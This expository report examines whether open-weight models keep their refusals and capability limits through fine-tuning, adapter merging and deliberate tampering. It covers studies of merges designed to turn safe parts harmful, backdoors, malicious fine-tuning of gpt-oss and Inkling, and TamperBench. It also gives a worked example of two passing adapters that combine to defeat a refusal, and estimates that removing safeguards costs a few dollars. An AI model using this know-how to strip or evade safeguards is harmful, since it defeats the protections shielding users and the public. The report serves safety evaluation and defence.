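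| Audio Flamingo 3 | Spoken questions, adapter | 7.7% | 20.2% | Roh and colleagues |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Transcripts of the same questions, adapter | 7.7% | 2.1% | Roh and colleagues |

Adapters trained on little data often did well. Guo and colleagues suggest that an adapter limits how far the final layers can move, and that this protection wears off as training continues. Changing all the weights also reduced their model's general ability. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55 percent, while the adapter trained on the same 100 examples scored 68.2 percent.

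The choice of model mattered too. The same maths problems that left Llama-3.2-3B unchanged caused serious damage to the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Selecting the training data helped in some cases. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on the questions worded least like harmful requests, its compliance with harmful requests fell below the original 4.6 percent. The same approach failed for the third audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni, whose compliance rose from 0.2 percent to between 1.7 and 9.6 percent. A standing instruction to refuse harmful requests brought compliance on this test to nearly zero in all three models, even in the versions where training had raised it most.

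None of these factors is reliable enough to replace a test. Most of the results also come from only one or two training runs, and repeated runs can differ, so whoever checks a claim may need to test several.

### What a behaviour claim is worth for an untested derivative

The developer's 99 percent figure describes the clinic's starting model and is weak evidence of how well the refusals will survive training. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples, which reduced its harmful answers from 6.2 percent to zero. They then trained adapters for both this copy and the ordinary model on 100 harmless examples. The rate of harmful answers rose to 24.5 percent in the copy with extra safety training and fell to 2.4 percent in the ordinary model. A customer who had chosen between the two by their published refusal rates would have ended up with the worse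 derivative.

The clinic's plan resembles the milder experiments, since it would train one small adapter on at most 1,000 notes. If the clinic uses a Llama model, it has some reason to expect most refusals to survive. But Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers ranged from 2.4 percent after training on 100 examples to 44.8 percent after 5,000, and the clinic's notes are unlike the data in either experiment. The clinic can't responsibly give a rate for its own model without measuring it.

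This supports the contract's requirement to test every version, and it shows that limiting adapter size and the number of notes is not enough on its own. The clinic's test would need dangerous requests sorted by subject, because refusals can weaken in one area and hold in others. Some of those requests should look like the clinic's own notes, since a problem may appear only in that format. The test would also need ordinary questions about care, because a model can refuse every dangerous request and still give bad advice.

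The original figure is still useful as a baseline. If the base model refused 99 percent of the developer's test requests and the clinic's version refuses 90 percent, training probably caused the drop. The clinic couldn't tell this without the original figure.

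## Does safety survive when adapters and models are merged?

The experiments so far each trained one model once, but modifiers also combine the results of separate training runs. Suppose the clinic has tested its notes adapter and found that the model's refusals are intact. It now wants the model to write better French, and on a public site it finds a French adapter whose maker reports the same result. The clinic can merge the two adapters in minutes without training, but the two good test results don't guarantee that the merged model will refuse harmful requests.

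### How merging works

Most merging methods begin with the difference that fine-tuning made. If W₀ is a matrix in the original model and Wᵢ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the difference τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀ is called a task vector. For an adapter, it is simply the product BA. Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by a chosen strength λ and adds them all to the original:

W = W₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

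If the strengths add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models. People use a negative strength to subtract a task vector and so remove an unwanted skill or behavior.

Other methods are designed to stop one fine-tune's changes from undoing another's. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each layer. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) kept the top 10 percent in its tests. TIES then checks whether the remaining changes to each weight mostly raise or lower it, discards those that go the other way, and averages the rest. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the others to compensate, so if it drops half, it doubles the rest.

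A small example shows how two harmless adapters can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a model has a single matrix W₀ with rows (4, 2) and (1, 1), and represents a dangerous request as the pair (1, 1). Multiplying the matrix by this pair gives a refusal score of 4 + 2 = 6 and a compliance score of 1 + 1 = 2. The model refuses because the refusal score is higher.

Adapter P is the column (−1, 2) times the row (1, 0), so it changes only the first column of W₀. Adapter Q is the column (−2, 1) times the row (0, 1), so it changes only the second column.

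| Version | Rows of the matrix | Refusal score | Compliance score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2), (1, 1) | 6 | 2 | Refuses |
| With P | (3, 2), (3, 1) | 5 | 4 | Refuses |
| With Q | (4, 0), (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | Refuses |
| With P and Q | (3, 0), (3, 2) | 3 | 5 | Answers |
| With half of each | (3.5, 1), (2, 1.5) | 4.5 | 3.5 | Refuses |

Adapters P and Q each cut the lead of refusal over compliance from 4 points to 1 when used alone. The model still refuses, so a test that only counts refusals would not detect the change. Together they cut the lead by 6 points, to −2, and the model answers. TIES checks for opposing changes to the same weights, but P and Q have no weights in common, so it would find nothing to resolve. Using half of each adapter keeps the refusal, but it may also weaken whatever useful skill each one added.

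A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. If P changes an early layer, Q's changes in later layers act on inputs that Q's maker never tested. So even an average of two models can behave in ways that aren't halfway between the two.

### Merging a safe model with a less safe one

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. They proposed using safety data as well as task data to choose how much each model contributes to the merge, so that a combination that stopped refusing harmful requests would score badly.

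One likely reason for the damage is dilution. Many merges use the pre-trained model, which has had no safety training, as W₀. The refusal behavior is then part of one task vector, and scaling that vector by a strength below 1 weakens refusals along with everything else in it.

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of merging method matters. The researchers merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama 3 trained for programming. On a standard set of harmful requests, the Instruct model gave harmful answers 21.5 percent of the time and the programming model 61.25 percent. The rate was 38 percent when they were merged with task arithmetic and 45 percent with TIES. Model Stock, which stays closer to the starting weights when the fine-tuned models differ greatly, gave a rate of 17.25 percent, lower than either original model's.

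A merge can also be less safe than either of its parts. In the same study, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 54.75 percent of the requests, a mathematics version of Mistral to 46 percent, and the TIES merge of the two to 62 percent. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a safety-trained model back towards its pre-trained version is "inherently at least as safe" as the pre-trained version. Its measurements are consistent with this, but the Mistral result shows that a merge's safety does not always fall between that of its parts.

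Ma and colleagues propose a repair that identifies the weights that matter most to each skill and leaves out changes to weights that several skills need. It cut the rate of harmful answers to 14.75 percent for the Llama merge and 16 percent for the Mistral merge, but usefulness suffered. When they merged the Llama Instruct model with a mathematics version, the result solved only 50 percent of a set of school maths problems, while the two original models had solved 81 and 79 percent. Ordinary task arithmetic did little better, at 55 percent.

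### When every part passes its own test

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, describe source models that are each harmless alone but produce a severely misaligned model when merged. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *From Purity to Peril*, report a similar result for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can misuse several safe models together even without merging them.

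In both merging studies, the researchers designed the parts to fail when combined. The results prove that testing each part separately can't rule out an unsafe merge, but they don't show how often one happens by accident. They still matter to the clinic because it knows nothing about the French adapter's maker, who could have designed it to fail the same way.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found an unintended failure in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They trained two versions of the small model Gemma-3-1B for safety purposes. One learned to grade medical requests on four levels of harm and was right 77 percent of the time. The other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests and refused 88 percent of them.

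The researchers merged the two versions using four methods. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 percent of the disguised requests, but none graded more than 12.9 percent of the medical ones correctly, which is worse than guessing. A refusal test would not have detected the loss of this grading ability, which a hospital would need if it used such a model to sort worrying messages from harmless ones.

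The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusal changes were four to five times as large as the grading changes in every layer and overwhelmed them. The refusal version had also trained on far more data. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both versions the same number of examples, three of the four merging methods still destroyed the grading ability. The fourth, a combination of DARE and TIES, restored it to only 20 percent, while refusals fell to 29 percent. These results come from one very small model and one pair of skills, always merged at equal strength, so larger models may behave differently.

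Other merged models have still refused harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) took five task-specific models derived from safety-trained ones and merged every possible pair. On average, the ten merged models complied with almost none of a standard set of plainly harmful requests. But attacks that exploited a flaw in the original model they shared tended to work on the merged models too. The clinic's plan looks more like this case than the Mistral one, since both of its adapters should have been trained on the same safety-trained model.

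### Adapters with the wrong base

The clinic can't assume even that. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether public adapters declared a base that exactly matched the model in question, and whether they changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5 percent of a random sample of 80 passed. One adapter offered for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. It would still load, but its correction BA was meant for a different W₀.

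Aharon and colleagues then merged four adapters that had passed, one each for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. At full strength, the merge lowered the model's score on school maths from 70.7 to 60.3 percent and on programming from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. At half strength, the scores were 70.5 and 56.1 percent. In a separate comparison, including the adapter with the wrong base increased the drop in the maths score from 9.2 to 21.7 points.

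The study measured skills, not refusals, so it doesn't show how safe these merges were. It does give the clinic an easy first check, because the adapter's configuration file often reveals a mismatched base. Aharon and colleagues warn that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

### Merging as a repair

A modifier can also use merging to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that blending a specialist model's task vector with one from safety training made the specialist safer and preserved its usefulness.

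*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea only to the layers that seem to need it. The modifier first trains a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. For each layer, the method then derives a set of safety-related directions from the weights before and after safety training, as SafeLoRA does. It projects the task adapter's update onto those directions and calculates ρ, the cosine of the angle between the update and its projection. If ρ is below a threshold, the update has departed too far, and the method blends it with the safety adapter's update for the same layer:

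ΔW = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Layers above the threshold stay unchanged. With α at 0.7, a blended layer gets 70 percent of the task update and 30 percent of the safety update.

The same group tested the method on telecommunications models in *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025). They trained three models on questions about telecom standards and engineering. They also examined two public models that others had trained first on large collections of telecom documents and then on instruction data with no explicit safety examples. The table gives results for the largest set of questions. Harmful answers are the share of responses that an automated judge flagged as unsafe when the models were given a general set of harmful requests.

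| Model | Telecom accuracy after training | Accuracy after repair | Harmful answers originally | Harmful answers after training | Harmful answers after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.7% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 36.7% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 47.3% | 11.3% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 48.8% | 48.8% | 18.2% | 34.5% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Tele-it (public) | 34.5% | 33.9% | 12.2% | 78.2% | 14.3% |

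Across all the models and question sets, the repair lowered telecom accuracy by at most 0.7 points. It also worked on 125 harmful requests about telecom networks written by specialists. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to these requests from 5.5 to 22 percent, and the repair reduced it to 5.2 percent.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold and α that best balanced safety and accuracy, and they mention no separate set of requests for making that choice. A simpler method, mixing safety examples into the telecom training data, did nearly as well. It gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful-answer rate of 10.1 percent on the general requests, with no loss of accuracy. SafeMERGE's advantage is that a modifier can apply it to an existing adapter.

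The most relevant result for the clinic comes from the original SafeMERGE experiments, which included training on biomedical questions. After that training, the repair cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 23.5 to 9.1 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. But the repair, like SafeLoRA, needs the weights from before safety training. Simple averaging was a reliable merging method, while TIES worked for one model on the maths task and failed in most other cases. The clinic would still have to test the repaired model.

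### Which combinations a contract covers

The clinic's adapter and the French adapter were each tested on the assumption that every other weight in the model was as the developer had released it. Merging makes both assumptions false, so under an assume-guarantee contract neither guarantee applies. The clinic's illustrative contract avoids this by forbidding merging. A more permissive contract would have to name each combination it covers, including the exact adapter files, the merging method and the strengths, and require a test of each merged model.

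That test should measure more than the number of refusals. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that a merged model's text can break down in places even as its overall scores improve. The clinic should therefore read some of the notes and repeat every test that either adapter had to pass.

As adapters are added, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. Five adapters can form 26 combinations of two or more. At 2,000 requests each, the clinic would need 52,000 answers, which a computer could produce. It would also need a stricter pass mark, because testing more combinations gives more chances for one to pass by luck. Twelve adapters can form 4,083 combinations, even without varying their strengths. Hitit and colleagues, who had twelve fine-tuned versions of each model, tested a random sample of 15 combinations of each size.

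Some systems choose a new combination of adapters for each request. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes one that selects and merges up to 20 at a time, so a contract could not list the results in advance. Adapter makers could help by designing adapters to be combined. *Palette* (2026), which lets authorised users relax refusals in chosen fields, trains each adapter to change almost nothing outside its own field, so that adapters can be added together with little interference. In the small example, if Q had no effect on the dangerous request, adding it to P would leave the refusal in place. Someone would still have to check that real adapters behaved this way on requests their makers had not anticipated.

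The clinic may not need to merge at all. Hitit and colleagues found that only one merging method, task arithmetic, reliably improved on the original model, usually by less than one percentage point on average. The clinic could instead load its adapters one at a time, drafting a note with the first and translating it with the second. It would then have two versions to test and no combinations. If something went wrong, it could also tell which adapter was in use. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging makes it harder to trace a fault to the adapter's provider.

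## Do claims about what a model cannot do survive fine-tuning?

The clinic has to retest its model's refusals after every round of training and every merge. It could skip a similar test for weapons skills if the developer had already shown that no version made within a stated budget reaches a dangerous level. Fine-tuning can invalidate a claim about how often a model refuses more easily than a claim about the limits of its abilities. But the second kind of claim can still fail if the developer's tests missed an ability, later training adds one, or someone finds a better way to use the model.

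### Why a ceiling is harder to break

A well-tested ceiling already covers every version in R(b), including the clinic's, because the developer removes the refusals before looking for the model's best result. The ceiling therefore holds even if the clinic's training weakens the refusals.

Adding knowledge also tends to take more work than removing a refusal. A model that refuses a request often already contains the knowledge needed to answer it, so someone modifying the model only has to change how it responds. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

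Anyone who wants to teach a model something new must first find or write the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that one set of documents and test questions on dangerous subjects, which its makers kept fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Training a model on the biology documents took only about 17 hours on two chips. Good data may therefore be a bigger obstacle than computation, but the paper cautions that the effort needed to build an effective dataset is not well understood.

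This advantage disappears if the model already has the ability and the tests don't reveal it. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the human experts' score. Methods that try to make a finished model forget a subject can also mislead testers. Tse and colleagues cite research in which these methods hid hazardous knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could defeat them. They also report that removing safeguards releases more dangerous capability in larger models than in smaller ones.

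### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published the best-documented attempt to find out how capable an open-weight model can become with further training. The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of several million dollars at most (they wrote "7 figures"). This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

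They wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach the level OpenAI calls High in biology or cybersecurity. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and added three open-weight models to the comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

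| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2, the closest rival |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
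| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed, using unpublished instructions | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, despite being trained specifically for that task. The researchers also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

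Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers tested models on hacking contests, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and on five simulated computer networks. On professional-level contests, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was below o3's. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional contests. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

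OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

### Weak points in the test

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes it safer to conclude that its release added little to what was already public. But the rivals' worst-case capabilities remain unknown, and their weights are just as easy to download.

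OpenAI's search for the strongest version of gpt-oss also had gaps. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, and that they gave the model only simple tools. They did not try further pre-training, which might have added knowledge that their method could not. Most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and some results had error margins several points wide.

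The results also gave no evidence that limiting biology data in pre-training had worked. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology text and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

OpenAI asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the method before release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted 9, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how far below a High rating the fine-tuned model was.

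The review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

### Later open-weight releases

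Casper and colleagues named gpt-oss as the only exception they knew of. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since reported a similar test of Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. Inkling has about a trillion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, which makes it roughly eight times the size of gpt-oss-120b.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered models offered no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. FAR.AI, an outside organisation, also looked for dangerous skills in Inkling before release. Neither it nor the three other groups that tested the models found a meaningful increase in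 risk.

Thinking Machines describes removing the models' refusals but not training them to get better at the dangerous tasks, so it explored a smaller part of R(b) than OpenAI did. It also compared the results with those of other open-weight models and gave no fixed level that the models stay below. Its finding is useful evidence about these two releases, but a clinic couldn't rely on it as an upper limit on what the models can do after more training.

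Tse and colleagues recommend malicious fine-tuning tests, but they don't say whether Z.AI ran any on GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to limit what a model can do by controlling what it learns. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from ordinary text, and others from the same text after filters removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge.

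The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, but the models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. In earlier studies, safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

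The researchers also tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest of those later safeguards. It trains a finished model so that its internal processing of a forbidden subject becomes scrambled.

| What the researchers did | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asked questions with no further training | Mostly resisted | Mostly resisted |
| Trained the model on the missing biology | Resisted through 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
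| Trained the model on unrelated text | Resisted | Failed quickly |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Trained the model and supplied the passage | Failed | Failed |

The result for unrelated text matters most to the clinic, because its staff could accidentally undo circuit breaking by training on ordinary notes. They would be unlikely to teach a filtered model about pathogens. Combining the two safeguards protected better against several attacks, but no combination withstood an attack that used both training and a supplied passage.

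The failure with a supplied passage is a serious gap, because many models can now search the web and read what they find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the dangerous information is easy to find, a person could get it without the model, so the model adds little. But a model might still help a novice understand and combine the search results. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model ignorant of a subject may search it less effectively, as human novices do. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

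Extra fine-tuning steps take little compute, so O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 is enough. Their 305 million tokens were about 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used in pre-training. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' safety case, about 10 percent of pre-training, would be roughly 180 times as much. The models were also small and fairly weak, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about proxy knowledge. A different attack might have recovered more.

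### Why filtering worked there and not in gpt-oss

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI left much more of the relevant biology in the data. Suppose a fact appears in five documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random. The chance of losing all five is 1 in 32, so the fact will almost certainly stay in the data. A filter that removes nearly every document on the subject would probably remove all five. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much.

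The two studies also made different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design with and without the filter, so they could attribute the difference in results to the data. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, and other differences between those two models could have hidden a modest effect.

A model's size may also affect how well filtering works. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. Thinking Machines says a capable model might use general reasoning to work out what a filter removed. Developers could help settle these questions by publishing how much data they filter, but Casper and colleagues say they often don't.

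OpenAI's researchers interpreted their result more reassuringly, suggesting that if halving the biology data made no difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. That may be true, but it would mean the model had already learned most of what it could from the data. The limits of the model's ability would then set the ceiling, and the filtering would do nothing to keep it low.

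Filtering training data seems better at supporting claims about what a model cannot do than claims about how it will behave. When other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a bad request, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can find. It is less clear how well filtering would work for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

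### Gains from new tools and methods

A model's maximum performance can rise even if nobody teaches it new facts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), the standard early survey of such improvements, expresses each one as a compute-equivalent gain. If a developer trained a model with computation C and would have needed C′ to reach the improved score by training alone, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 10 means that the technique raised the score on that test as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have.

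| Technique | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a second model | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
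| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tasks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Step-by-step reasoning required no training, so a budget that covers only fine-tuning would exclude it. A ceiling must also specify which tools a modifier can use and how many attempts the model gets.

These figures describe past gains and don't predict what a modifier could add to a current model. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains applied to only one kind of task. Developers have also built several of the techniques into their models. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to reason and to browse the web before release, so a modifier couldn't get the full benefit of those techniques again. In OpenAI's test, asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common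 answer didn't improve its biology scores.

But most of gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. A company that fixed these problems to get a better programming assistant might also make the model better at hacking, even if it intended no harm and used no hacking data.

Modifiers can also build on one another's work. METR notes that OpenAI's test did not cover the case where a biology start-up retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights. Anyone could then continue cheaply from the start-up's version, so the budget in a ceiling should count everything anyone has spent on a version since the base model's release.

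### A stated budget and an expiry date

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring now than it was in August 2025, when OpenAI used it to show that gpt-oss was mostly below a strong closed model that was itself below High. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three of its newest models, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The weights of gpt-oss haven't changed, but someone modifying them could now try to improve them with the help of much stronger models, if those models' safeguards allowed it.

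A ceiling therefore needs a date as well as a budget. A complete one might read: "Until 1 August next year, no version of this model made with up to $5 million of computation, and used with web access and up to 100 attempts per question, will score above 60 percent on this test of laboratory skills." The developer should also state the amount of computation directly, because $5 million will buy more if prices fall.

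The developer can choose the expiry date by retesting the old weights with new tools and seeing how fast the best score is rising. Suppose the limit is 60 percent and the best version scored 45 at release. Six months later, with newer tools, the best version scores 50. At that rate it would reach the limit in another year, so the developer should set the expiry date well before then. Progress could also jump suddenly, which is a reason to leave a larger margin. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

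Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a model's training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release changes materially. These triggers work well for changes that the developer makes or hears about, but an expiry date is still necessary because someone else may improve the model without telling anyone.

When an open-weight model's ceiling expires, the developer can't restrict access while it runs a new test. Tse and colleagues say the response must then come from the wider ecosystem. A developer that expects its ceiling to last two years should therefore ask, before publishing the weights, whether defences against the dangerous capability will be ready by then. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, partly to give defenders time to prepare.

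If the ceiling on the clinic's base model expired, the therapists could reasonably keep using their version to draft notes, but the clinic could no longer cite the ceiling in its own safety argument until the developer repeated the test.

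## Can the cost of removing safeguards be measured and promised?

When an open-weight model could help someone do serious harm, its developer has to rely on safeguards in the weights. Enough fine-tuning will undo any of these safeguards, so a developer can promise at most that removing them will be expensive. Outside tests have usually found that removing them is cheap.

### Tamper resistance as a curve

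A safeguard may hold against someone who spends a dollar and fail against someone who spends a thousand, so it makes sense to describe tamper resistance as a curve. Let h(m) be the harm score of a version m, from 0 to 1, let u(m) be its score on a test of usefulness, and let m₀ be the released model. For each budget b:

T(b) = the highest h(m) among versions m in R(b) with u(m) ≥ 0.9 × u(m₀)

T(0) is the released model's own harm score. T(b) never falls as the budget b grows, because a larger budget only adds to the versions that can be made. With a good safeguard, T(b) stays low until b is large. As with a capability ceiling, testing gives only a lower bound on T(b).

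The usefulness condition keeps broken models out of the comparison. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for the highest harm score they could get, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state may agree to help with a weapon, but the instructions it gives are unlikely to be much use. They therefore counted only versions that lost at most 10 percent of their original score, so a model that started at 45 percent had to keep at least 40.5.

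*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could make a safeguard very hard to remove by overwriting the weights with noise, but nobody would want the model. Anyone who publishes a curve should therefore also publish u(m₀), the released model's usefulness.

### From training steps to dollars

A budget is made up of training steps, examples, computation, money and skill, which don't convert neatly into one another. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran some attacks of 1,000 steps each. One used 32 examples per step and another used 64, so the second processed twice as much text.

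A rough conversion for the larger of those runs, on a model with 8 billion weights, assumes each example is 512 tokens long. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token.

- Tokens: 1,000 steps × 64 examples × 512 tokens ≈ 33 million
- Operations: 6 × 8 billion × 33 million ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸
- Time on one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second: about 1.1 hours
- Cost at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour: about $3.30

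At the same rates, 5,000 steps would cost about $16, or $66 with texts four times as long. This agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Someone who tried forty different settings for 1,000 steps each would spend about $130, and a promise should include that search in its budget.

This sum doesn't account for skill and data. Someone who has never trained a model can't buy the ability for $3.30, but might find software that automates most of the process. Once one person has published a modified model, others can use it without that skill.

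### TamperBench

TamperBench is the broadest attempt so far to compare models under the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some were only pre-trained, others were also post-trained, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

The researchers tampered with each model in nine ways. For each model and method, they used software to try 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful version that met the usefulness condition. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

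| Kind of tampering | Average harm score across models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to give in to jailbreak prompts (three kinds) | 0.84, 0.79 and 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on harmful data | 0.82 |
| Training an adapter on harmful data | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data in several languages | 0.76 |
| Disturbing the model's internal states while it runs | Comparatively mild for models with 7 to 8 billion weights |
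| Training on harmless data (all weights, or an adapter) | Milder, but still raised harm |

Every model had at least one version that scored above 0.74 for harm. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Some of that harm was present before tampering, since Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64.

Post-training had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. After tampering, post-trained models were somewhat less harmful than those without post-training in the Qwen3 family, but more harmful in the Llama family. The Llama models refused about as often with or without post-training, but the post-trained ones seem to have written better answers when they complied. A developer therefore can't assume that post-training makes a model harder to misuse.

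After training on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. The clinic should treat 0.35 as a pessimistic estimate for models of this kind, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that did the most damage, whereas a clinic would choose settings that produced good notes.

Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller searches, which they call preliminary, on two larger models. After training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families, so size alone did not protect them. Both are far smaller than Inkling, which has a trillion weights.

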